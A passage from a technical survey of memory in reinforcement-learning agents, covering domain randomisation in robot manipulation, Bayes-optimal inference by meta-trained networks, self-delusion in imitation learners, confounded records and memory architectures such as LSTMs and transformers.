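A policy can handle this variation by moving in one cautious way that works tolerably with any parameters. It can also infer the parameters from its first movements and adjust, which requires memory.

### Pushing a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the damping of each joint, which varied from 0.2 to 20 times its default value. Their main policy used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. They compared it with a memoryless network and with one that received the last eight states and actions, about a third of a second of history.

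| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The LSTM did best, but the evidence is weak because there were so few trials. On the robot, its lead of 22 percentage points over the memoryless policy is only about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference, so it could be due to chance.

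Randomisation had a much larger effect than memory. It raised the memoryless policy's success rate on the robot from 0 to 67 per cent. The LSTM did worse than that when training left out some of the variation, with a success rate of 48 per cent when the puck's friction was fixed during training and 25 per cent when it was trained without simulated sensor noise. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the fully randomised LSTM still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials.

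### Turning a block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the same approach to train a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on a target or completed 50 rotations. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

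| Policy | Critic used in training | Mean rotations | Median rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM | 18.8 | 13 |
| Memoryless | LSTM | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Memoryless | Memoryless | 4.6 | 3 |

The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time. But in a simulator without randomisation, memoryless and LSTM policies learned equally fast and reached the same performance, so memory helped only when the context varied. Part of its advantage could have come from smoothing out sensor noise, which the randomised simulator also added.

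The comparison on the real hand is also weaker because Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the three policies at different times. The robot often broke, and repairs changed its behaviour. A year later, OpenAI retested the same LSTM policy for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). By then the hardware had changed, and the median fell from 13 rotations to 2. Hardware changes can therefore lower performance as much as removing memory appeared to. The LSTM also did better in the randomised simulator, where this problem doesn't arise, although that comparison used a single training run per design.

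Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM's memory state holds information about the physical parameters. After five seconds of simulated handling, the memory state was enough to predict correctly whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The block's dimensions varied by at most 5 per cent either way. Successful prediction shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it.

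### Erasing the memory during a trial

The Rubik's cube work gives stronger evidence that memory affects behaviour, because OpenAI interfered with the policy's memory directly. OpenAI trained an LSTM policy with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulated environment and gradually widens the range of each parameter. The method repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and tests the policy there, widening the range if the policy does well and narrowing it if the policy does badly.

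OpenAI then ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. The average time per flip fell over the first few flips and levelled off at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. The average covers only trials that reached 50 flips. Including trials that ended early in hard environments would have raised the average for the early flips, so even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to improve.

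After the 10th and 30th flips, OpenAI disturbed the system in one of three ways:

- Erasing the memory state made the next flips slower, and the policy then sped up again. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of the trial, because the cube was already well placed in the hand.
- Drawing new physical parameters also slowed the policy, and it failed more often than after an erasure. The likely reason is that its memory still described the old parameters.
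- Disabling a random joint made failures much more common. They then became rarer, but the policy never did as well as it did when the joint was broken from the start.

The second and third tests break the assumption that the context stays constant. Training on fixed contexts doesn't reward a policy for discarding old evidence, which may explain why the policy didn't fully adjust to the broken joint. Another possible explanation is that it had less time to learn about the fault.

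### Robots that remember events

Robotics research on memory in 2026 mostly concerns events the robot has seen, not physical parameters it has to infer. *MemoryVAM* (2026) tested a real robot on tasks where the camera image alone doesn't show which action is right, such as a shell game and returning an object to its original position. With memory, the robot succeeded in 78 per cent of trials on average, while a memoryless policy performed very poorly whenever it couldn't see how far the task had progressed. An object's original position is a constant context that the robot sees once and has to remember, while the number of times the robot has picked something up is a hidden quantity that changes.

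*Gated Memory Policy* (2026) tests both uses of memory. Some of its tasks require the robot to recall a colour or a position. Others are closer to domain randomisation, and give the robot several attempts at pushing, flinging or casting an object so that it can correct its movements between attempts.

However, a memory doesn't guarantee good results. *Mem4Act* (2026) describes a policy with a learned summary of its history, which beat the general-purpose robot model π0.5 by 32 points in simulation and 53.5 points on a real robot. On the real robot it beat Mem-0, which also has an explicit memory, by 59 points, so Mem-0 did worse there than π0.5. Mem-0 lacked π0.5's pretrained ability to control a robot, and it was originally designed to have a separate controller trained for each task, whereas this test required one controller for all four.

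### How the loss grows with the horizon

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study how much reward a policy trained with domain randomization can lose on the real system. They assume that the real system is one of M simulated contexts, that training finds the best history-dependent policy when all M are equally likely, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The simulation-to-reality gap is the informed policy's return on the real system minus the trained policy's return there.

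Their bounds for a horizon of H steps, leaving out constants, are as follows.

| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| Any two contexts differ clearly at some state-action pair | At most proportional to (log H)³, for fixed M, D and separation |
| Contexts may be arbitrarily similar | At most D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)) |
| The hardest such problems, for any policy | At least √(D · M · H) |
| Memoryless policy, worst case | Proportional to H |

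Chen, Hu and colleagues state the last result without a formal proof, but the ten-step example shows it. In that example, a memoryless policy earns on average 0.3 less per step than the informed policy, so in at least one context it loses at least 300 over 1,000 steps. The agent that follows the lead loses less than 0.84 in total.

The square root appears when contexts are hard to tell apart. Suppose one of two actions succeeds with probability ½ and the other with probability ½ + ε, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It needs about 1/ε² attempts to find out and loses ε on each wrong choice, so its total loss is about 1/ε. If ε is very small, the agent may never find out, but it can't lose more than εH over H steps. The worst case is when these two amounts are equal, at ε = 1/√H, which gives a loss of about √H. Over 10,000 steps, this is about 100, or 0.01 per step. The loss per step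 shrinks as the horizon grows, even though the agent may never identify the context.

To prove the upper bounds, it is enough to find one policy that does well in every context, without describing what the trained policy does. If some policy loses at most C in every context, then the trained policy's losses across the M contexts add up to at most MC, because it has the highest average return. None of these losses can be negative, so the trained policy loses at most MC on the real system. When the contexts are clearly separated, a policy that does well in all of them can visit the state-action pairs where they differ, rule out the wrong contexts and then act as the informed policy would.

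The assumption about D excludes mistakes that can't be undone. If the first action commits the agent to one of M branches and only one branch ever gives any reward, the evidence comes too late for memory to help. Dropping the block is a similar mistake for a robot hand.

Memory can also fail if the real system is too unusual. In a simplified version of an example by Chen, Hu and colleagues, the first action always gives a reward of ½. The second gives less than ¼ in all but one context, where it gives 1. Over 100 steps with 405 equally likely contexts, trying the second action once loses more than ¼ in almost every context. The possible gain in the exceptional context adds at most 50/405, or about 0.12, to the expected reward, so the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the second action. If the real system is the exceptional one, the policy earns 50 less than it would by always taking the second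 action.

For parameters with a continuous range, the bound therefore grows as the simulator becomes less likely to draw a context close to the real one. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies one remedy, fitting the ranges to recordings from the real system before training. OpenAI found that wider ranges transferred better. With equal training time, automatic randomisation achieved a median of 11.5 block rotations on the real hand, compared with 1 for narrower ranges set manually. This need not contradict the bound, which assumes that the ranges already include something close to the real system, because the narrower ranges may not have done so.

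### New levels as hidden contexts

A context can be hidden from an agent even if it sees the complete state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* considers an agent that trains on a limited number of levels and then meets new ones. The training levels are compatible with many rules for how unseen levels work. Each rule is a possible context, and the agent's posterior after training is its prior at the start of a new level. The paper calls this problem an epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge of the environment. If the agent's prior before training is correct, its expected return on new levels equals its expected return in this POMDP.

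In the paper's main example, an agent sees a picture of clothing and has to guess its category. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and the agent guesses again. An agent that knew every picture's category would need no memory. But on a new picture, a trained agent can only assign probabilities to the categories.

Suppose that these probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. An agent with memory should guess the categories in order of probability and never repeat one. It then makes 0 wrong guesses with probability 0.64, and 0.60 on average. A memoryless agent can't tell that it has already guessed, so it does best to randomise. If it names category y with probability π_y, it makes 1/π_y − 1 wrong guesses on average when y is correct. Its overall average is

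Σ_y p_y/π_y − 1.

This is lowest when p_y/π_y² is the same for every category, so π_y must be proportional to √p_y. Here the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. The best memoryless agent therefore names the most likely category with probability 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely category, stopping after 20 guesses | 7.20 |
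| Random, in proportion to √p | 2.24 |
| Most likely category first, then any of the four at random | 1.44 |
| Each category once, in order of probability | 0.60 |

Standard training leads to the first strategy. On the training pictures the agent's first guess is always right, so it never learns what to do after a mistake. In an experiment with 10,000 training pictures and ten categories, an agent trained this way did worse on new pictures than agents that changed their guess, though all did equally well in training.

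The paper also tested this idea on four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program. Its method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random selections from 200 levels and penalises each for deviating from a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On new levels, LEEP's return was higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of an untrained policy, which didn't happen with LEEP.

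These results support the claim that uncertainty about new levels matters, but they don't measure the value of memory. LEEP's final policy is memoryless and handles uncertainty by randomising, like the second strategy in the table.

### When memory adds nothing

Memory is unnecessary if one memoryless policy is best in every context, as in balancing a pole. It isn't enough for the policy to be best in nearly every context. In an example adapted from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, an agent can "stay" for a reward of 0 or "switch". Switching earns 1 in a context with probability 0.99, but −200 in the other. The policy that always switches is best in 99 per cent of cases, yet it averages −1.01 per step. Without memory, the agent should always stay and earn nothing. With memory, it can switch once and continue only if that goes well. Over 100 steps it then expects

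−1.01 + 99 × 0.99 = 97.

The same example shows why memory may have no value in a short episode. With two steps, switching once and then deciding has an expected return of −1.01 + 0.99 = −0.02, so staying is better. Trying the switch is worthwhile only with three or more steps.

Memory also adds nothing if the current observation always reveals everything about the context that affects the best action. *RecallFlow* (2026) compared robot manipulation tasks that require memory with tasks that don't. On tasks where the robot had to remember one item, memoryless policies never did better than chance, while a policy with a long history succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of trials. On RoboMimic, a benchmark where the current observation is enough, adding a long history to the same kind of policy lowered its success rate, because the policy had to learn to ignore inputs it didn't need. RecallFlow's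 own memory avoided this loss, averaging 89.0 per cent compared with 86.2 per cent for the same design without memory.

### What memory costs in training

Policies with memory can be harder to train. *DeXtreme* (2022), another project on turning a cube in a robot hand, could train LSTM policies only after raising the discount factor from the 0.99 used for memoryless networks to 0.998. If the discount is interpreted as a chance of stopping at each step, this extends the average episode from 100 to 500 steps. Later rewards then count for more, and these are the rewards that benefit from learning about the context early. OpenAI also tried a recurrent network for tracking the Rubik's cube by camera, but couldn't train it well enough in the time available. In Peng and colleagues' randomised simulator, however, the LSTM learned faster than the memoryless policies.

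The amount of computation depends on the type of memory. A recurrent network does a fixed amount of computation per step, but *MATE* points out that training can't process all the steps of an episode in parallel. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, can be trained in parallel, but it processes the whole history at every step. Its total computation grows with the square of the episode's length, so an episode ten times as long takes about 100 times as much.

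Training on varied contexts often takes more computation than the memory itself. Andrychowicz and colleagues' policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours on their computers) to learn to turn the block without randomisation, and about 100 years (50 hours) to do equally well with randomisation. The Rubik's cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months of training.

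## 2019 to 2026: whether trained agents act as Bayes' rule prescribes

A network can earn high rewards in many contexts without having learned to weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires, because a cruder rule may earn almost as much. To test whether trained networks follow Bayes' rule, researchers have worked out what the best possible network must compute, and have compared trained networks with the exact solution in problems small enough to compute it.

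### Why training leads to Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) begins with a network that only makes predictions. A sampler draws a context, hidden from the network, and generates a sequence from it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened.

Suppose the network has to predict rewards in the ten-step example and the agent always goes left. As in Guez and colleagues' tree search, 80 per cent of the episodes with a rewarded first "left" are in context A, so a second "left" is rewarded in 68 per cent of them. After a first reward, the average penalty is lowest if the network predicts 0.68, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. The network doesn't have to apply the rule, because the training data already contain the right proportions after every history. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning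 on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this amortised inference. The network does the heavy computation once, in training, and afterwards needs little computation to give approximately Bayesian answers.

The argument also constrains the memory. A recurrent network predicts from only its latest input and memory state, so two histories that require different predictions must leave it in different memory states. At the optimum, the memory state is therefore a sufficient statistic. For a coin with unknown bias, the counts of heads and tails are sufficient. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like that of the paired counts.

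An agent trained on reward can be Bayes-optimal without remembering its whole belief, since it only has to choose well. In the ten-step example, an agent that has a lead of six after six outcomes will see only three more before its last action. Those three cannot overturn the lead, so the agent can forget its size and keep going the same way. A predictor would still need the exact lead to get every probability right.

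Training may stop well short of this optimum. Ortega and colleagues note that the number of different responses an agent must learn can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, unless many histories require the same response. The ten-step example is easy in this respect because the 262,144 possible histories of nine actions and rewards produce only ten possible leads.

The sampler also determines which prior the network learns. If 90 per cent of training episodes are in context A, the optimal agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A and goes left until it has seen two more outcomes for B than for A. This makes it slow to adapt in an episode from context B, but it is the correct response to the training distribution. De Vries and colleagues therefore distinguish the sampler used in training from the prior a designer may have in mind.

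### Trained networks beside exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known solutions. In ten of them, an LSTM network predicted the next value from a distribution with unknown parameters. The other four were two-armed bandits. The team trained ten networks per task, and each episode had 20 steps and a newly drawn context.

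For predictions, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones. For bandits, they compared expected rewards, because several policies can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten networks for each task behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour. The networks also still did well in episodes of 30 steps, longer than any they had trained on.

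The reference agent for the bandits used the Gittins index, which assumes an infinite horizon and is only approximately optimal for episodes of 20 steps. The bandits were also small, and Duan and colleagues' recurrent agent did worse than the same index on larger ones. Good results on short problems therefore don't guarantee that training will find the optimum on long ones.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the agents' internal computations. They treated each agent as a machine whose memory state changes with each input. One machine simulates another if every memory state of the second can be matched to a state of the first, so that both give the same outputs and move to matching states. To test this, they trained a separate network to translate between the two agents' states and checked how well the translated states reproduced the original agent's outputs.

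The trained networks' states could be translated well into those of the Bayes-optimal agent, but the reverse translation was not always accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, the Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because both sequences contain two heads and one tail. A trained network may be in a different state after each sequence. Translating from the network to the Bayes-optimal agent can merge these two states, but the reverse translation can't recover which one the network was in.

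Part of this evidence is weaker because untrained networks gave similar results. Their memory states were often easy to translate into the exact agent's, since a large random network gives almost every history its own state and so preserves the information without training. Two to four directions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance in the trained networks' states, but the figure was already 93 to 98 per cent in untrained networks. The better evidence is that the translated states produced the right outputs after training.

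Networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a fixed number of recent steps, did much worse than the LSTM when that number was small. On some tasks they almost caught up when they could see the whole episode, but on others their performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

### How much of the belief is in the memory

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, extended the comparison to problems with movement and partly hidden states. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action, and estimated the mutual information between the memory state and the exact or simulated belief. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if the two are independent.

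In one of their problems, the T-maze, an agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until the junction, where the signal determines whether the agent should turn up or down. The signal is a constant context that the agent sees only once.

| Problem | Correlation between information and return | Information in the best agents |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 cells | 0.82 | About 6.5 bits, out of a possible 6.67 |
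| T-maze, 100 cells | 0.53 | About 7.0 bits, out of a possible 7.66 |
| T-maze, 50 cells, with random moves | 0.55 | At least 4.5 bits |
| Mountain hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | Return rises sharply between 2.5 and 4.5 bits |

During training, both the return and the networks' information about the belief increased. Types of network that learned better policies generally had more of this information. In the first maze, no network with less than 5 bits of it reached the highest return.

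However, these totals are a poor measure of what an agent knows about the context. The 50-cell maze has 102 non-terminal states, 51 positions in each of two layouts. Position accounts for log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits and the layout for only one, so an agent could score 5.67 bits even if it had completely forgotten the signal. The hiking problem is a closer match to a hidden context, because the agent never sees which way it is facing and must infer it from noisy altitude measurements.

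Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the best action. As training went on, the networks' memory held less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones, as one would expect of an agent that keeps only the useful part of the belief. The memory still held information about the belief when the agents acted at random, but less.

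A correlation with return doesn't prove that the policy uses this information. OpenAI's memory-erasure test is more direct evidence of use, but nobody could compute the Bayes-optimal policy for the robot hand, so the trained policy couldn't be compared with it.

### Imitating an expert who knew the context

The networks described so far learned from predictions or from rewards for their own actions. A method that needs fewer resources is to record an expert and train a network to predict the expert's next action. This works badly if the expert knew the context but the network doesn't have access to it.

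Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Once this choice is added to its history, the model predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the true probability is one half.

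The error comes from applying the same update to two kinds of action. After the expert takes action a and receives reward r, the belief should be

p(c | a, r) ∝ p(c) · π_E(a | c) · p_c(r | a),

where π_E(a | c) is the probability that the expert takes this action in context c. After the model takes the action itself, the middle factor has to go:

p(c | do(a), r) ∝ p(c) · p_c(r | a).

The notation do(a), from causal inference, means that somebody set the action from outside, without regard to the context. The probability of the action therefore cancels, as it does in the derivation of the belief, which requires the agent to choose from its history alone.

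Suppose the expert in the ten-step example always takes the better action. An imitator that makes this mistake picks "left" or "right" at random, becomes certain that it is in the context where that action is better, and repeats the action nine times, whatever rewards it gets. It picks the better action in half of the episodes.

| Agent | Expected total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Imitator that counts its own actions as evidence | 5.00 |
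| Imitator that counts only the rewards as evidence | 7.01 |
| Bayes-optimal agent | 7.21 |
| Expert who knows the context | 8.00 |

The first imitator does no better than an agent without memory, although its predicted return is 8.0. The second chooses each action with the probability that the expert would take it, given the rewards so far. This amounts to posterior sampling with a new draw at every step, so it also has that method's losses.

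The problem can occur even with an imperfect expert, and imitating a better expert can make the mistake worse. If the expert picks the better action 90 per cent of the time, each "left" the imitator takes multiplies its odds for A by 9. A missing reward divides them by only 4, so even a failed "left" leaves the imitator more confident in A. A missing reward outweighs the false evidence from the action only if the expert is right less than 80 per cent of the time.

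Ortega and colleagues ran a similar calculation on a bandit with five arms. The best arm paid with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25, while the expert pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent. Over 20 rounds, imitators that counted their own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, while those that didn't found the best arm in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference. When an imitator counts its own actions, each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by 6. A failure to pay divides them by only 3, so the odds still double.

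### What recordings can't supply

The model has learned the recordings correctly, so a larger network or more recordings won't solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues solve it by letting the model act during training. The model picks an action, which goes into its history, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The model's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Because the model chose its action without knowing the context, that action is no longer evidence about the context, and the model learns to rely on the results of its actions.

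This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. With recordings alone, training fails as soon as the model's choice differs from the expert's, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, since that expert may have been in a different context. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

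The mistake causes little harm if observations quickly reveal the context. It does not arise if the expert had no information beyond the model's observations. An agent trained on its own rewards, as in RL², avoids it because its training histories contain actions it chose without knowing the context.

### Confounded records

Recordings of an expert who knows the context can also mislead a learner that uses them to estimate rewards rather than to imitate the expert. In the ten-step example, a perfect expert is rewarded 80 per cent of the time whether it chooses "left" or "right". A learner that doesn't know the context should expect a reward only 50 per cent of the time from either action. Statisticians call the context a confounder because it influences both the action and its result.

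Confounding can reverse a comparison. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are at high risk, but the records omit this, and that an aggressive treatment raises survival from 90 to 95 per cent in low-risk patients and from 50 to 60 per cent in high-risk ones. If doctors recognise the risk and treat 80 per cent of high-risk patients but only 20 per cent of low-risk ones, recorded survival is 67 per cent with the treatment and 82 per cent without it, so the treatment appears harmful although it helps both groups.

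*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, December 2025) presents a correction for confounding in contextual MDPs. It relies on the context persisting, so that successive states carry information about it. For each action, the method estimates how each observed state depends on the previous one, puts the estimates in a matrix and inverts it. The resulting weights turn the recorded rewards into an estimate of what a different policy would earn. The method would fail if the environment drew a new context at every step, because earlier states would carry no information about the current context.

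They tested the method on a simulated intensive care unit with four visible health states, three levels of treatment and two hidden risk profiles. The method's policy earned about 1.4 per cent more reward than one learned directly from the records, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The method's predictions of patients' health were also more accurate from the second hour on.

The proof assumes that the matrix linking the previous visible state to the current pair of state and context is invertible, but with four visible states and two contexts, that matrix has eight rows and four columns, so it has no inverse. Using several earlier states as evidence might supply the missing information. The method also corrects the rewards but not the transition probabilities, which are still averaged over the doctors' choices. If the hospital example recorded survival as a change of state, the misleading figures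 of 67 and 82 per cent would remain. The policy is also memoryless, so it does not infer a patient's risk during treatment.

### Transformers that adapt within their input

A transformer can take the whole history as input, so it can adapt to a context without a separate memory state or any change to its weights. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. Many such systems learn from recordings, so it matters who produced the recordings and what they knew.

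Algorithm distillation, introduced by Laskin and co-authors in 2022, trains a transformer on the histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm as it improves at a task. The transformer learns to predict the algorithm's next action and so to reproduce the improvement. The algorithm wasn't given the context, so its actions depend only on its own history. If the transformer's input includes that whole history, the actions carry no extra evidence about the context and the delusion doesn't arise. If the input includes only recent steps, the actions may still reflect earlier results that are missing from it.

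The decision-pretrained transformer, introduced by Lee and co-authors in 2023, is trained on labelled examples to predict the optimal action from a set of past interactions and a current state. If whoever produced those interactions didn't know the context, the ideal output is the posterior probability that each action is optimal. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities is doing posterior sampling. An agent that always takes the most probable action would be Bayes-optimal in the ten-step example. Neither agent would read the map in the example with 100 doors, because reading it is never the labelled action.

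Values offer a way around this limit. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a transformer to estimate the total future reward Q(h, a) of each action a after history h. In September 2026 they compared this method with training the same kind of transformer to predict the recorded actions. For a recorded step with reward r that leads to history h′, the training target is

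r + max_{a′} Q(h′, a′).

This is the Bellman equation with the history in place of the state and belief. With suitable data, its exact solution gives the Bayes-optimal policy. Reading the map would have a high value because of the rewards that follow, provided that the data included examples of someone reading it.

Lin and colleagues argue mainly that learning values makes better use of poor data than imitating actions does. A transformer that imitates random actions learns to act at random, whereas one that learns values can learn which of those actions earned reward. In a ten-armed bandit with 200 steps, the value method outperformed imitation on data from both random choices and LinUCB, an algorithm that favours promising and uncertain arms. It also did better in most navigation tasks. The exception was expert data from a task where the agent has to find a hidden key and then a door, because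 rewards were too rare to provide useful targets.

They also removed parts of the method on Darkroom, a navigation task in which the agent has to find an unseen goal:

| Version | Reward with random data | Reward with expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.46 ± 3.27 | 18.29 ± 4.06 |
| Trained on recorded returns instead of the target above | 9.33 ± 3.01 | 13.77 ± 3.68 |
| Without the history | 0.38 ± 0.61 | 0.34 ± 0.65 |

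Without the history, the agent earned almost nothing. The intervals measure variation between 300 test episodes, so they don't show how much the results would change if Lin and colleagues repeated the training.

The transformer also needs a history that helps show which task it is in. Lin and colleagues point out that two tasks can look identical but reward opposite actions, as contexts A and B do. Past results from the current task help to tell them apart, but an unlabelled mixture of results from both tasks doesn't.

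Value targets don't remove confounding. If the ten-step recordings came from an expert who always knew the context, "left" and "right" would both appear worth 8.0 at the start. The maximum in the target can also pick an action that is rare or absent in the data and whose estimated value is far too high. Lin and colleagues reduced this error but didn't eliminate it in five training runs on a bandit designed to expose it. Adding a standard penalty for such actions brought no reliable further improvement.

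Their theoretical guarantee has a term of order

√L · T² / n^(1/4),

where T is the number of steps, n is the number of recordings and 1/L is the probability of the rarest combination of history and action in the data. In the ten-step example with random actions, there are 524,288 such combinations at the last step alone, so L is at least that large. The term falls below 1 only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ recordings, ignoring constants. Because the bound counts every history separately, it is far too loose to be useful here, and the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

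### Language models

A language model is also a sequence model trained on recordings of people who had information it lacks. The hidden context might be a user's preference, a writer's purpose or the rules of a game. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues applied their argument to language models, using the example of an imagined restaurant assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu has tacos. When the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers again, because it still treats its own earlier answer as evidence about the menu.

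The same calculation applies to a user's preferences. Suppose a user is equally likely to want short or long answers, and 90 per cent of the writers in the training text match the length to their reader's preference. A model that has learned this pattern writes a long answer. If it treats that answer as written by someone who knew the user's preference, its odds that the user wants long answers rise to 9 to 1. The user then makes a complaint that is three times as likely from someone who wants short answers, and the odds fall to 3 to 1. The correct odds are 1 to 3, because only the complaint is evidence.

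As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose treating the user's words as observations and the model's own words as actions. This is difficult in training because any word could come from the user or the model, and the two cases call for different updates. They also warn that training a model on text it generated earlier will confirm its mistakes. The effect is small if the user's messages are informative enough.

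This argument is theoretical, and Ortega and colleagues didn't test it on a language model. It applies most directly to models trained only to predict text. Training a model on rewards from its own conversations puts its uninformed choices into the histories it learns from, which could weaken the effect.

Lin and colleagues adapted their value method to language-model reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it improved on imitation by an average of 1.81 per cent across different mixtures of training data. This result doesn't show how well a language model infers a hidden context, because the problems contain all the information needed to solve them and the comparison has no Bayesian baseline.

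The ten-step example could provide such a baseline. A model that plays it and averages 5.0 might be ignoring the rewards, or it might be treating its own first choice as evidence. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the model a history with one unrewarded "left" and changing only who made the choice. The model's belief in context A should be 0.2 if it chose at random, and 9/13, or about 0.69, if the choice was made by an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. A model that gives the same answer in both cases does not distinguish its own actions from an expert's.

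## 2020 to 2026: the design of the memory

A trained agent's memory has to serve as its belief over contexts. When the context is constant, this belief doesn't depend on the order of the transitions. Yet most agents use recurrent networks or transformers, which became popular in language processing, where word order matters. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much these memories retain and have tried simpler ones that ignore order.

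### What each memory keeps and costs

A recurrent network rewrites its memory state at every step. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, each number in the memory changes according to

new value = (1 − z) · old value + z · new content,

where the network chooses z between 0 and 1 at each step. If z stays at 0.01, 37 per cent of an old value remains after 100 steps but only 0.7 per cent after 500. The network can protect a value by keeping z close to 0, but it has to learn this from rewards that may come hundreds of steps later.

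A causal transformer keeps a separate record of every step in its window and compares each new step with all the earlier ones. It doesn't have to select in advance which information to keep, but the agent loses anything older than the window.

A simpler memory is a running total. A network turns each transition into a vector, called an embedding, and the agent adds up the embeddings. A transition then counts as much after 500 steps as after one. *MATE* compares the costs over an episode of T steps:

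| Memory | What it keeps | Work at step t | Work over the episode | Parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | One vector, rewritten at each step | Constant | Proportional to T | No |
| Causal transformer | A record of every step | Proportional to t | Proportional to T² | Yes |
| Sum of embeddings | One running total | Constant | Proportional to T | Yes |

Linear recurrent units are an exception to the first row because they can train in parallel. They multiply the memory by fixed factors of magnitude less than 1 before adding each new input, so every input fades exponentially. In the limiting case where the factors equal 1, the memory is a sum of the inputs.

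Training the recurrent part of a network may matter less than expected. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze recurrent units at their random initial weights and trained only the layers around them. This cut one agent's trainable weights from 1.12 million to 0.33 million. The frozen networks recalled signals over hundreds of steps and matched trained ones on most tasks, which fits Mikulik and colleagues' observation that untrained networks already preserve much of the history. However, Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which frozen networks failed at counting tasks, and inferring a context from repeated noisy outcomes requires something very like counting.

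### Remembering a signal and learning to fetch it

An agent can fail a memory task because it forgets, or because it fails at credit assignment and never learns which early action made a late reward possible. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, built two versions of the T-maze to separate these causes.

In the passive version, as in Lambrechts and colleagues' T-maze, the agent sees the signal at the start. It receives a small penalty for every step on which it falls behind schedule, so it soon learns to walk straight ahead. The only difficulty is remembering the signal. The best return is 1, and the best memoryless agent averages 0.5.

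In the active version, the signal is one step behind the starting point. The agent has to go back to see it first, and this detour does not affect its rewards until the last step of the episode.

Transformer agents solved the passive maze at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than the best memoryless agent. In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformers had enough memory for that length and reached the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle. Using two layers instead of one helped only at lengths up to about 100 steps.

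Transformers also tended to learn more slowly than LSTMs on tasks that need little memory, where the agent only had to work out a robot's hidden velocity or position from recent observations.

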